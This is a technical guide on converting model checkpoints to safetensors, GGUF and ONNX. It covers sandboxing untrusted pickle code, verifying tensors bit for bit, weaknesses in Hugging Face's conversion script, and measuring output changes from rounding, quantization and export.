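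The 2026 flaw is a race condition, in which an attacker changes something after a program checks it but before the program uses it. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 8.5 out of 10 in *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* says the flaw affects versions up to 1.19.0 and could allow an attacker to run code and gain higher privileges. Wiz concludes that nobody should rely on containers alone and that systems need at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine.

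The hardware and drivers bring their own risks:

- The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports an attack that gained administrator rights on the host. Rowhammer attacks access some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighboring ones. This one worked despite the card's error correction.
- Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) covers a single NVIDIA bulletin, from 30 September, that listed 98 flaws in the company's GPU display driver. NVIDIA rated 63 of them high.
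- KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* reports that an attacker used a GPU driver flaw to get into a container at a South Korean cloud provider in late 2026. The provider later found malicious code on some hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines, but hasn't explained how it got there.

The Korean case may not involve an escape through the GPU, but a converter gains so little from a GPU that even a small risk is hard to justify.

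### Leaving nothing to take

The conversion machine should contain only an operating system, the converter, its libraries and the model's files. If downloading from a private repository requires a token, the download process can use it and pass on only the files. HiddenLayer warned that someone who used the hosted service to convert a private repository could have had their token stolen, giving an attacker access to all their private models and datasets.

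Each job should start a machine from the same clean disk image, convert one model and then delete the machine. This prevents the lasting changes that HiddenLayer demonstrated on its replica, and it keeps one publisher's code away from another publisher's model. A large model's checkpoint files can share a machine because they come from the same source and are parts of the same converted model.

An attacker could also use the machine's processor to mine cryptocurrency, and a faulty or hostile file may never finish loading. Limits on time and memory deal with both problems.

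### Treating the output as untrusted

After a full load, the output file can contain anything, because code in the checkpoint may have written it. It may be a pickle with the extension `.safetensors`, or a malformed safetensors file that exploits a bug in a particular reader. The next process should therefore check the file's structure with the reference safetensors library and reject it if it isn't valid.

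A blank virtual disk of fixed size is a safer way to move the converted file out of the machine than a folder shared with the host. Hostile code can fill a shared folder with thousands of files, or create a link in it to one of the host's own files, which a program that doesn't check for links may then read. With the virtual disk, the converter writes the safetensors file directly to the disk, starting at the first byte, without creating a file system. The host doesn't have to open a file system that hostile code may have damaged, and the code can't write past the end of the disk. The next process uses the safetensors header to find where the file ends.

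Logs are a second output. If engineers need them to investigate failures, the host should limit their size and store them as plain text, and no program should act on their contents.

None of these measures prevents the code from altering the weights before saving them, and the resulting safetensors file would still be valid. An attacker gains little by doing this to their own model, because they could have put the altered weights in the original checkpoint. It would be far more serious if the code could alter other publishers' models, which is why the fresh machine is important.

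### Why verification needs its own machine

HiddenLayer could disable the size check because the check ran in the same process as the checkpoint's code. Hugging Face's script has a more thorough check that compares each tensor in memory with the one it has just saved. This catches ordinary saving mistakes, but after a full load it would have a similar weakness. If the checkpoint's code changed a weight in memory from 1.0 to 1.5 before the script saved it, the new file would also contain 1.5, and the two would match without the code having to interfere with the comparison.

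The verifier should run on a different machine from the conversion, because code in the checkpoint may have left a program running in the background or changed the Python installation that a second process on the same machine would use. The verifier should take the original from the fetcher's storage, where the conversion machine can't change it.

The verifier also needs a safe way to read the original. If it fully loaded the file too, the file's code could tamper with the check in the same way. A static reader avoids this for most checkpoints and can compare the two files tensor by tensor.

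The rare models that need a full load are harder to verify, because a static reader can't supply numbers that only the loading code produces. The verifier can still check the tensors' names, shapes and number types against the model's source code, and compare any tensors the file stores directly. Repeating the full load on another fresh machine would add little, since hostile code could produce the same false result twice. The team has to trust the publisher for the remaining tensors.

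This setup is worth using for every conversion, including those that need only a restricted load or a static reader. PyTorch's restricted loader has had serious flaws, and a static reader also has to parse hostile data. With one setup, nobody has to decide in advance which files are dangerous.

### One job from download to release

Suppose a team wants a speech model. The checkpoint stores most of the model's weights in compressed form, and only the publisher's compiled library can expand them. The team can't reproduce that step, so two engineers have approved a full load. They know from the model's source code that the finished model should contain 100 million weights, each a 32-bit number.

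1. **Fetch.** The fetcher downloads the checkpoint and the library from the public sites without opening either. It records their exact versions and hashes and puts them in quarantine storage.
2. **Prepare.** The launcher checks the hashes and creates a microVM with three disks. One holds the operating system and converter, and another the checkpoint and library. Both are read-only. The third is blank and receives the output. The tensors need 100,000,000 × 4 = 400,000,000 bytes, and the team allows up to 1,000,000 bytes for the header. With the eight-byte length field, the largest acceptable file is 401,000,008 bytes, which the launcher rounds up to a whole number of disk blocks.
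3. **Convert.** The converter loads the checkpoint, which runs the publisher's code, and writes a safetensors file to the blank disk. The launcher stops the microVM when the job ends or after an hour, whichever comes first, and deletes everything except the output disk.
4. **Receive.** The receiver reads the header length from the output disk. If the header is 40,000 bytes long, the file should end after 8 + 40,000 + 400,000,000 = 400,040,008 bytes. The receiver copies exactly that many bytes to a new file and checks it with the reference library. It ignores the rest of the disk.
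5. **Verify.** The verifier compares the new file with the quarantined original as far as a static reader allows, and with the tensor list from the source code. It records the result together with the new file's hash.
6. **Publish.** The publisher computes the hash again and compares it with the verifier's record, in case someone has replaced the file since the check. If the hashes match and the file passed, it copies the file to the internal registry.

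Each stage has access only to what it needs:

| Stage | Can read | Can write | Network and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetcher | The public sites | Quarantine storage | Internet access to those sites, with a read-only token if necessary |
| Launcher | Quarantine storage and the clean disk image | The new machine's disks | Control of the conversion host only |
| Converter | Its two read-only disks | The output disk and its own temporary memory | None |
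| Receiver | The output disk | The staging area | None |
| Verifier | Quarantine storage and the staging area | The verification record | Internal storage only |
| Publisher | The staging area and the verification record | The internal registry | The only credential that can write to the registry |

The receiver and verifier parse files that may be hostile, so each should run in its own sandbox. If any stage fails, the publisher releases nothing. The original stays in quarantine, and an engineer decides whether to investigate the file, correct the converter or reject the model.

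## Checking that the converted tensors match the originals

Copying a tensor into another format involves no arithmetic, so the copy should be bitwise equal to the original, meaning that it has the same name, shape, number type and stored bits. A team should accept a converted file only if every tensor in it is bitwise equal to one in the original and someone can explain every entry that appears in only one of the files. Without the second condition, a file missing a whole layer could still pass, because all the tensors it kept would be correct.

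This standard suits conversions that keep each tensor's number type. A conversion that rounds weights to fewer bits needs a looser test, usually a comparison of the two models' outputs.

Comparing values is a slightly weaker check than comparing bits, because a 32-bit zero can be positive (bytes `00 00 00 00`) or negative (`00 00 00 80`), and ordinary arithmetic treats the two as equal. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, found a similar case when they tried to rebuild published GGUF files from their sources. For two models, the files they built on an Arm processor differed from the published ones in one tensor, where blocks of zeros had different bytes but the same values. The difference was harmless and came from how each processor rounded. A plain copy does no rounding, so a verifier can treat any changed bit as an error.

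### Reports of changed models

Some users of Hugging Face's converter say it changed their models. Casey and colleagues found 27 of the converter's proposals with at least two comments from human developers. A main concern in these discussions was whether the new file worked. Commenters described corrupted files, worse performance and, in one case, a fine-tuned model that behaved like its base model. Casey and colleagues suggest that saving to safetensors may sometimes damage the weights.

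Reports that a model's output changed after conversion are weak evidence that the conversion altered its tensors. In *Converting LLaMa 2 bin files to safetensors changes the output*, milad-a describes "completely different results" after converting a fine-tuned language model. But milad-a ran the original with Transformers and the converted file with TGI, a separate program for serving models, so the change in software could have caused the difference. Comparing the tensors would have shown whether the conversion altered them.

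### Listing the tensors in both files

The verifier makes an inventory of each file and compares the two inventories. It runs outside the process that loaded the checkpoint (see the previous section).

1. **List the original.** A static reader records each tensor's name, number type, shape, storage file, offset and stride. It also lists every entry that isn't a tensor.
2. **Compute a digest for each tensor.** The reader puts the tensor's numbers in row order, with the least significant byte of each number first, and computes the SHA-256 hash of the result. SHA-256 reduces data of any length to 32 bytes, and a change to a single bit gives a completely different result.
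3. **List the output.** The reference safetensors library validates the file and supplies the names, types and shapes. The tensor bytes are already in the right order, so the verifier hashes them as they are.
4. **Match the two lists by name.** Type, shape and digest must all agree.
5. **Explain what remains.** The verifier records a reason for each unmatched entry. If it has no reason for one, the file fails.

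Row order matters in step 2 because the original may store its numbers in a different order. For the transposed matrix from the section on static readers, the verifier should hash 1, 3, 2, 4. If a faulty converter had copied the numbers in storage order, the digests would differ.

The digest doesn't cover the shape or number type. A row of four numbers has the same bytes as a two-by-two matrix of the same numbers, and the bytes `00 00 80 3F` mean 1.0 as a floating-point number but 1,065,353,216 as an integer. Step 4 therefore compares the shape and number type as well as the digest.

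The static reader in step 1 should be a different program from the converter. If the same program does both jobs and ignores strides, it makes the same mistake twice and the digests still match. Barmina, Pirchert and colleagues (2026) took this precaution in *BrainSurgery* when they tested a tool for editing checkpoints. They wrote a separate verifier, which used neither the tool nor its results, to check names, shapes, types and bytes. In three of the tests, on models including GPT-2, the tool multiplied a single tensor by 1, which should leave the whole checkpoint unchanged. Across these and ten smaller tests, all 679 output tensors passed the verifier's checks.

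A team can build the inventory with pt-loader, whose package page, *Safe parser-based PyTorch checkpoint converter to safetensors*, documents a `load_pt` function that returns the tensors as NumPy arrays, ready for hashing. An earlier version wrote 16-bit numbers as 32-bit ones, so the team should first test `load_pt` on a small 16-bit file. If pt-loader also converted the checkpoint, PyTorch's `FakeTensorMode` can supply the shapes, strides and offsets for the check instead.

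Comparing tensor names and shapes is a quick first test. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool for tracing which model another was derived from, and notes that safetensors headers, which hold the names and shapes, take up only kilobytes. The tool then samples the weights, reading 100 to 300 MB of a model of about 15 GB. This is enough to recognize a related model, but a verifier has to hash every byte because a damaged tensor could lie outside the sample.

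A pickle and a safetensors file never have the same hash, so the check has to compare the tensors, although hashing the whole file would be simpler. Even two conversions of the same model may differ. Liu and Tsai converted one publisher's weights to a 16-bit GGUF file and reproduced the published file exactly, twice, on a different machine. When they used a newer version of the converter, the tensor data still matched but the metadata didn't.

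### Differences that have a good explanation

A correct conversion usually produces some differences between the two lists. The table shows the common ones and what the verifier should confirm before accepting them.

| Difference | What to confirm |
|---|---|
| Names have lost a wrapper such as `state_dict` | Each name inside the wrapper corresponds to exactly one name in the output, and there are no weights outside the wrapper |
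| One of two tied names is missing | In the original, both names have the same storage, offset, number type, shape and stride |
| The numbers are in a different order in the file | The digests agree once the reader has applied the original's strides |
| The new file lacks some stored numbers | No tensor in the original uses those numbers |
| Entries such as training settings or an epoch count are missing | The entry contains no tensors or arrays, and the model doesn't need it |

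The fourth row covers cases like the five-number slice from the first section. PyTorch stores 7,992 bytes of numbers for that slice, but a safetensors file needs only 40.

A GGUF converter renames tensors, and for Llama-family models it also reorders the rows of some attention weights, as *modelDNA* points out. So the verifier has to apply the same renaming and reordering to the original tensors before it computes the digests.

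### Tied tensors

Tied tensors need the most care, because a correct conversion may leave out some of their names. Hugging Face's *Torch shared tensors* describes a model that uses one layer twice, under the names `a` and `b`. The layer's 100 × 100 weights and 100 biases take up 40,400 bytes. The state dict lists four tensors (`a.weight`, `a.bias`, `b.weight` and `b.bias`), but PyTorch stores only two, so the PyTorch file is about 41 kB instead of 80 kB.

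Safetensors has no way to record that two tensor names share the same data. Hugging Face's main reasons are that some libraries, such as TensorFlow, don't support sharing, and that sharing would complicate loading tensors one at a time. The restriction is unrelated to security, and Hugging Face says it could reconsider.

Its `save_model` function therefore writes `a` and leaves out `b`. The matching `load_model` function detects that the model's code uses one layer for both names, so it doesn't report `b` as missing. A program that reads the file another way may report two missing tensors, even though nothing is wrong.

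Equal digests don't prove that two tensors are tied. A model might have two separate bias vectors that each contain 100 zeros, and a converter that deleted one would leave the model without a tensor it needs. *ZipLLM* (2025) saves storage by hashing every tensor in a collection of models and keeping one copy of each distinct one, but its system can still restore every name. The verifier should check the original tensors' storage, offset and stride to see whether the names refer to the same stored data.

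Tensors may also overlap only partly. In the PyTorch example from the first section, `numbers` holds 1 to 9 and `evens` holds 2, 4, 6 and 8 from the same storage. Neither can replace the other, so the converter should write both in full. For exact ties, a team can either keep one name or write the values twice. Writing them twice takes more space, but it keeps every name, so the comparison needs no exceptions.

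### What Hugging Face's script checks

The function `convert_file` in `convert.py`, the script behind Hugging Face's conversion service, converts each file. The table lists its steps in order.

| Step | Weakness as a check |
|---|---|
| Open the checkpoint with a restricted load | No later step reads the tensors from the original file again |
| If there is an entry called `state_dict`, keep only that entry | The script discards everything else without recording it |
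| Find names that share storage and delete all but one in each group | Partly overlapping tensors count as duplicates |
| Make the remaining tensors contiguous and save them | None, if the tensors are correct at this point |
| Compare the sizes of the two files | Only growth of more than 1% causes an error |
| Reload the new file and compare each tensor with `torch.equal` | The script compares only the tensors that it hasn't deleted |

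The second step can lose weights. Some training programs save two versions of a model, the latest weights and an average over recent training steps, and the average often performs better. If the latest weights are under `state_dict` and the average is under another name, the script keeps only the latest weights. The conversion also stops with an error if the state dict contains anything other than tensors, such as a number or a list.

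In the third step, the script keeps a name whose tensor covers the entire storage. For a checkpoint with `numbers` and `evens`, it would keep `numbers`, delete `evens` and add a metadata note linking `evens` to `numbers`. The note doesn't record which four of the nine numbers belonged to `evens`. Hugging Face's *Torch API* similarly warns that `save_model`'s metadata is not enough to recover the full sharing structure.

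The script also has to choose which of two exact duplicates to keep. It looks up the model's class in Transformers, which may list the names that are safe to drop. If the lookup fails for any reason, the script ignores the error and keeps the name that comes first alphabetically. For GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, it would keep `lm_head.weight`, the output matrix, whereas with Transformers' list it would have kept `transformer.wte.weight`, the input matrix. A program that looks only for the input matrix might then fill it with random starting values.

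The last step would not detect any of this, because it compares the saved file only with the tensors still in memory after the deletions. In principle, if a bug deleted every tensor, the script would have nothing to compare and would report success. The comparison does catch errors in writing or reading the new file.

An older version of the script, also on Hugging Face's site, had another check for Transformers models. It built one model from each file and compared the names reported as missing, the tensors that shared memory and the outputs for a test input. The current version still contains `create_diff`, the function that described differences in missing names, but never calls it. Removing the check made sense for security, because the check opened the untrusted checkpoint again and ran the model. An inventory makes it possible to compare names again without either step.

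The older version also handled duplicates worse. It grouped tensors by the memory address of their first number and kept only the first one listed in each group. If a checkpoint listed the top row of a matrix before the matrix itself, the script kept the row and deleted the matrix. The converter's discussion board on Hugging Face has a report called "PR was sent with missing weight", but the cause isn't clear from the title. Files from the older version may still be in use, so a team that downloads a ready-made conversion should compare it with the original too.

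### GPT-2 small and the size check

The smallest GPT-2 model shows how much the size check can miss. Its vocabulary has 50,257 entries, and the model represents each one with 768 numbers. As 32-bit numbers, this matrix takes up

50,257 × 768 × 4 = 154,389,504 bytes,

or about 154 MB. The whole model has about 124.4 million weights, which take up 498 MB.

GPT-2 uses the matrix twice, to read its input and to choose its output, so a saved state dict can have two names for it. Suppose a team converts a fine-tuned copy whose file is 498 MB. The script stops if

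(new size − old size) / old size > 0.01.

| What the new file contains | Size | Change | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The matrix once | 498 MB | 0% | Passes |
| The matrix twice | 652 MB | +31% | Stops with an error |
| No copy of the matrix | 343 MB | −31% | Passes |

The file-size check probably exists to catch duplicated tensors, which waste space, and it does that well. But it rejects a converted file only if the relative increase in size exceeds 0.01. Lost data always makes that number negative, so the check accepts a file made useless by missing data, even though it rejects one with harmless duplicates.

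Rejecting size changes in either direction would catch the missing matrix but not smaller losses. One of GPT-2's bias vectors has 768 numbers and takes up 3,072 bytes, about 0.0006% of the model. Its absence would be too small for any practical size limit to detect, but comparing tensor names would reveal it.

File sizes are also hard to interpret without such a list. Hugging Face's *gpt2* offers the same model in several formats:

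- The TensorFlow and Flax files are 498 MB each, which matches the weights.
- The PyTorch and safetensors files are 548 MB each. The extra 50 MB is the size of twelve 1,024 × 1,024 attention masks, one for each layer. The masks are fixed tables that stop the model from looking ahead in the text, and training doesn't change them.
- The file for Rust programs is 703 MB. That is about 154 MB more than the PyTorch file, so it most likely contains the vocabulary matrix twice.

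All these files may be correct, although the largest is 41% bigger than the smallest.

### What `torch.equal` compares

The script's last step relies on `torch.equal`, which is too strict and too lenient. According to PyTorch's *torch.equal* documentation, a tensor containing NaN is never equal to another tensor, even one with identical contents. A single NaN in a checkpoint therefore makes the script report a mismatch even when the copy is perfect. An engineer who investigates would find a problem in the original model, although the error message describes a conversion failure.

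The function also ignores number types. In PyTorch's example, it treats the integers 1, 2 and 3 as equal to the floating-point numbers 1, 2 and 3. A converter that changed a tensor from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers would also pass the check, since the values stay the same. The script doesn't change types, but someone who adapts it could add a step that does.

PyTorch recommends `torch.testing.assert_close` for more thorough checks. As PyTorch's *torch.testing* explains, this function compares number types by default and can treat NaNs as equal. However, it accepts a difference of up to

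absolute tolerance + relative tolerance × |expected value|.

If a function compares tensors with an absolute tolerance of 0.00001, a weight could change from 0.000002 to 0.000009 without causing an error. A team that uses such a function should set both the absolute and relative tolerances to zero and turn on `equal_nan`. Even then, positive and negative zero count as equal.

Digests avoid these complications because they are computed from the tensor's raw bytes. A tensor containing NaNs keeps the same digest if the converter copied it exactly, and a changed type shows up in the inventory. The verifier should still count NaNs and infinities separately and report them, since the model may be faulty even if the conversion was correct.

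### Files from the wrong version

Publishers often split a large checkpoint into several files, called shards, and add an index that lists which shard holds each tensor. Another bug in the script affects these models when a user asks it to convert a particular revision (a saved version of the repository). The script downloads the index from that revision but the shards from the repository's current version, because the line that downloads the shards omits the revision.

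Suppose a team has approved a revision from March, and the publisher uploads retrained weights in June under the same file names. A request for the March revision would combine the March index with the June weights. Every tensor would still match, because the script compares the new files with the June shards it downloaded. The functions for single-file models pass the revision on correctly.

The new index can also list tensors that no shard contains, because the script copies all the original names into it, including any tied names it has deleted. The script never checks that the shards contain every tensor in the original index. The verifier should combine the inventories of all the shards and compare the result with both indexes. This would also reveal missing shards, which can result from a conversion that stops partway. When Barmina and colleagues interrupted their own tool after it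 had saved one shard, it left a partial checkpoint.

A correct conversion can also go out of date. In *Does not update outdated models*, Ed noticed that the hosted service skipped any repository that already had a safetensors file, even if the publisher had since changed the original. The current script still does this by default. Users could get old weights from the safetensors file and new weights from the original, which might explain some of the reports of changed behavior. Ed suggested storing the original's hash or revision in the converted file.

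An in-house pipeline should do this in its verification record, which the file's publisher can't edit. The record should include the exact revision, the hash of every original file, the hash of the output, the tool versions and any explained differences. If the fetcher downloads all the files from one fixed revision and the converter reads only those copies, the shard bug can't occur.

### When no static reader can parse the original

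GPT-2 small's PyTorch file probably dates from about 2019, before PyTorch adopted ZIP archives, and pt-loader rejects files that old. The team should first try another static reader, since some support files from very early versions of PyTorch. If that fails, a restricted load should open the file, because it needs only three imports, all on PyTorch's approved list.

If none works, the team can load the original twice, in separate fresh sandboxes. The first sandbox converts the file. The second, which never receives the converted file, loads the original with a different version of PyTorch and writes out only an inventory of tensor names, types, shapes and digests. A verifier on a third machine then compares that inventory with the converted file.

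If the converted tensors match the originals, an accident such as a disk error, an interrupted save or a bug in one version of the library is unlikely to have changed them. The tensors can still match if both loaders make the same mistake. Using different versions of the library reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the versions share much of their code.

After two restricted loads, matching digests are good evidence that the numbers came from the file, unless the file exploited a flaw in the loader. After two full loads, matching digests show little, because hostile code in the file can produce the same false result twice. That code could even send the verifier an invented inventory that matches the false output.

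For a ZIP archive, the verifier can get stronger evidence without interpreting the pickle, because the storages are ordinary files that it can hash. If an output tensor fills a whole storage in row order, as most weights do, its digest should equal the storage's digest. If hostile code had changed even one weight, the tensor's digest would not match any storage's.

This test doesn't confirm that each tensor has the right name. GPT-2's twelve layers have tensors of the same shapes, so code that swapped two layers would pass. The test also can't confirm tensors that the loading code calculates or that use only part of a storage. An engineer has to account for these individually or trust the publisher.

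If the two inventories disagree, the team should reject the conversion until someone finds the cause. The cause may be harmless, such as a class that fills an unused tensor with random numbers whenever it loads. But malicious code can also behave differently on different machines, and loading the checkpoint a third time to get a majority would not establish which result is right.

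## Conversions that change the numbers

Some conversions can't produce a bitwise equal copy because their purpose is to change the numbers or the calculation. A cast stores each weight in a number type with fewer bits. Quantization reduces the precision further, often to between two and eight bits per weight. Exporting a model to a computation graph such as ONNX may leave the weights unchanged, but it replaces the code that uses them.

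A team should first convert the checkpoint without loss and verify the result, then make any of these changes as a separate step with its own tests. If it changes format and precision together and the model's answers get worse, it can't tell whether the cause is rounding or a tensor the converter damaged.

### Rounding to 16 bits

A computer stores a floating-point number as a sign, a power of two and a multiplier between 1 and 2. For example, 0.1 is 1.6 × 2⁻⁴. Float32 uses 23 bits for the fractional part of the multiplier, float16 uses 10 and bfloat16 uses 7 (Yuan, Li et al., 2025, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*).

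Bfloat16's seven fraction bits divide the range from 1 to 2 into 128 steps. Rounding moves the multiplier by at most half a step, or 1/256 (2⁻⁸), so the relative error of a bfloat16 weight is at most about 0.4%. Float16 has 1,024 steps, so its relative error is at most 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.05%.

The number 0.1 equals 1.6 × 2⁻⁴. Bfloat16 stores the fractional part of 1.6 as a whole number of 128ths, so 0.6 × 128 = 76.8 rounds to 77, and the stored number is (1 + 77/128) × 2⁻⁴ = 0.10009765625. Float16 uses 1,024ths, so 0.6 × 1,024 = 614.4 rounds to 614, and the stored number is 0.0999755859375.

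These limits hold only in a type's normal range. Bfloat16 covers nearly the same range as float32, but float16 covers a much smaller one. Its largest number is (2 − 2⁻¹⁰) × 2¹⁵ = 65,504. Numbers slightly above that round down to it, and numbers from 65,520 upward become infinity. Below 2⁻¹⁴, about 0.00006, the gaps between float16 numbers stop shrinking, so the relative error grows until the smallest weights become zero.

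| Original | In bfloat16 | Error | In float16 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10009765625 | 0.10% | 0.0999755859375 | 0.02% |
| 1.00012 | 1 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.01% |
| 70,000 | 70,144 | 0.21% | Infinity | – |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0000000100117 | 0.12% | 0 | 100% |

Casting from bfloat16 to float16 is often lossless because float16 has more mantissa bits. Only weights outside float16's normal range can change, so the converter should count them before casting.

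A cast is easy to verify because its result is predictable. The team rounds the verified copy with a second program and compares the result bit for bit with the converter's output. This confirms that the converter rounded correctly, but the team still has to test whether the rounded model works.

### Quantization to GGUF

The most widely used quantization methods for GGUF files are the k-quants, which use two to six bits per weight. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, describe how they work. The 4-bit version divides the weights into small blocks of 32 and gives each block a scale and a minimum. It stores each weight as a whole number from 0 to 15, and the software that runs the model recovers an approximate weight as

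whole number × scale + minimum.

Suppose a block has a scale of 0.02 and a minimum of −0.15. A weight of 0.043 becomes (0.043 + 0.15) / 0.02 = 9.65, which rounds to 10. The recovered weight is 10 × 0.02 − 0.15 = 0.05, an error of 16%. A weight of 0.001 in the same block becomes 0.01, ten times its original value. The error can be up to half the scale for a weight of any size, so relative errors are largest for small weights.

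The quantizer tries several scales for each block instead of calculating one from the largest and smallest weights. It keeps the scale with the smallest total error, counting errors in some weights more than others, and then rounds the scales and minimums. Another family of GGUF methods, the i-quants, also uses sample text to decide which errors matter, so the result depends on that text as well as on the weights.

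A team can still check a quantized file for accidental errors by repeating the quantization with the same version of the tool, the same settings and the same type of processor. The two files should have identical tensors. The processor can affect the result; Liu and Tsai's blocks of zeros, for example, had different bytes on an Arm processor. But the team can't use any limit on the error in each weight to determine whether the model still gives good answers.

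### Comparing outputs

The team therefore has to compare what the two models do with the same input. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and then converts the logits to probabilities. The team can compare two models at three levels:

- **Logits:** how far the scores differ
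- **Top tokens:** how often both models rank the same token first
- **Task scores:** how well each model does on a set of questions or jobs

The original and converted models should process the same fixed text. If each generates its own answer, the first token that differs changes the context for every later token, so later differences are a poor measure of the conversion's effect. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) avoids this by feeding a finished answer to a trusted copy of the model, which calculates its logits for every position in one pass.

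The size of a change in the logits doesn't by itself determine whether the top token changes. If the original model gives one token a logit of 12 and the next best 5, a change of 0.4 in each has no effect on which ranks first. But a small change can reverse the order when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same model, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there.

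### How much the original varies

Those two runs used the same weights. Their results differed because numbers were rounded during the calculation, which made the sums depend on the order of additions. For example, the next bfloat16 number after 1 is 1.0078, so adding less than half that gap (0.0039) to 1 rounds back to 1. If 0.0016 and 0.0027 are added together first, they make 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0078. If each is added to 1 in turn, the result is 1.

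In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a large Qwen model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the random choice of tokens switched off, and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The main cause was batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The number of requests affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers.

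Three studies give an idea of the normal spread:

- *MarginGate* (2026) reports that changing the batch size altered between 0.32% and 0.59% of tokens, depending on the model and the test. It counted only positions before the first difference in each answer.
- Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran each of their tests 50 times and tracked the ten most likely tokens at each position. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, but around 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large variations were mostly in probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.
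- Yuan and colleagues ran models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU number and batch size. With bfloat16 arithmetic, one reasoning model's score on AIME'24, a set of 30 mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points.

The second result helps in judging individual disagreements. A different top token is unremarkable if several tokens were about equally likely in the original model, but it deserves investigation if the original's top token had a probability of 99%.

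The studies disagree about the effect of batch size. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. A team should therefore measure the variation on its own equipment instead of relying on a published figure.

It can also remove much of the noise. When Thinking Machines Lab used GPU routines whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a program for serving models. These routines still give different results on different kinds of GPU, a problem that *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses by restricting the arithmetic to one standard operation.

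A simpler option is to run the test in float32. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, over 90% of answers diverged between set-ups in bfloat16, but only 2.2% in float32. Float32 takes about twice the memory and time, which matters less for a test than for everyday use.

### Setting a tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues wanted to check whether a company that runs a model for others is really running the one it advertises. They first measured how much honest set-ups differ from a reference, then flagged anything that differed more. A conversion team can do the same:

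1. Choose several thousand positions in texts like those the model will handle, and store them as token numbers so that both models get exactly the same input.
2. Run the original on them several times, with the batch sizes and GPU types that the organization uses. Treat one run as the reference.
3. Compare the other runs with the reference, and record the differences in logits and the share of positions with a different top token.
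4. Run the converted model and compare it with the same reference.

Suppose four repeat runs of the original produce a different top token from the reference at 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.4% and 0.6% of positions. An exported model that differs at 0.5% is within that range and passes, but one that differs at 3% has a fault that the team should find. The team should check the largest logit differences as well as the average, because a rare bug may barely change the average.

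This tolerance suits graph exports that keep the precision of the weights. A 4-bit model will fail it even if the quantizer worked perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues' method could tell 4-bit models from the originals almost without error after 300 tokens. For quantization, the organization has to decide in advance how much loss it will accept on the tasks it cares about, and the spread only shows whether a measured loss is real.

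Small test sets make that hard to judge. Two more wrong answers on AIME'24 lower the score by almost 7 points, which is less than the standard deviation Yuan and colleagues found for unchanged weights. The same model's standard deviation was about 1 point on MATH500, which has more problems.

### The Llama 2 report

The Llama 2 report from the previous section is a good example of a test that can't answer its own question. milad-a was careful to keep the sampling settings the same and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to just 0.01. After a lot of testing, milad-a was confident that the file format was the only variable. But the serving software had changed as well:

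| | Transformers | TGI |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | Tested | Not reported |
| Safetensors file | Not reported | Tested |

The report compares opposite corners of the table, where both the file format and the program differ, so its result mixes their effects. Comparing the two files within one column would show the effect of the format, and comparing the two programs within one row would show the effect of the software.

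Karvonen and colleagues found that just switching one Qwen model between Hugging Face's software and vLLM, another serving program, changed its output about as much as compressing its working memory to eight bits. The effect was very small for a Llama 3.1 model, though, so rounding seems an unlikely explanation for completely different answers. The two programs may have prepared the prompt differently, such as by adding different special tokens. Running the safetensors file in Transformers would have been a quick way to narrow down the cause.

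### Export to ONNX

An exporter translates each operation in the model into one or more ONNX operators. For example, PyTorch's function for finding the largest value in each row becomes two operators, one for the value and one for its position. The exporter may then merge or rearrange operators to make the model faster. Even a correct translation can add numbers in a different order, and a faulty one produces a model that runs normally but performs a different calculation from the original.

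The main study of such faults, *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), examined 200 resolved problem reports, half about PyTorch's ONNX exporter and half about TensorFlow's. The exporter crashed in 56% of them and produced a wrong model in 33%. About three quarters of the faults were in the step that translates individual operations.

They also exported thousands of models and compared the outputs before and after export. Some were real models from Hugging Face, and a program generated the others at random from supported operations. The table covers the models that exported successfully and loaded in ONNX Runtime.

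| Exporter | Real models with different output | Generated models with different output |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 11 of 1,372 (0.8%) | 100 of 981 (10%) |
| TensorFlow | 9 of 1,221 (0.7%) | 220 of 263 (84%) |

The high figures for generated models are partly due to a very strict test. Jajal and colleagues counted any difference of 10⁻⁷ or more as a failure, the limit that PyTorch's checking tool used. Neighboring float32 numbers just above 1 are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so for outputs above 1 even the smallest possible rounding difference fails. The program that generated the models uses a limit of 10⁻³, 10,000 times looser. Jajal and colleagues note that engineers had no established way to choose between such limits, which is a good reason to measure how much the original model's outputs vary.

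Strictness doesn't explain all of the differences. Of the 320 generated models whose output differed after export, 312 contained a sequence of operators that never appeared in a correctly exported model. The exporters' test suites also included almost none of those sequences. An unusual architecture is therefore riskier to export than a popular one.

Exporting one checkpoint successfully doesn't guarantee that the next will export correctly. Among checkpoints of T5, a Google language model, 183 exported correctly with TensorFlow's exporter and more than 100 failed at some stage. Jajal and colleagues couldn't find out why. The exporters have changed since 2023, so the failure rates may have too. The team should compare each model's outputs before and after export, and repeat the comparison after updating the exporter.

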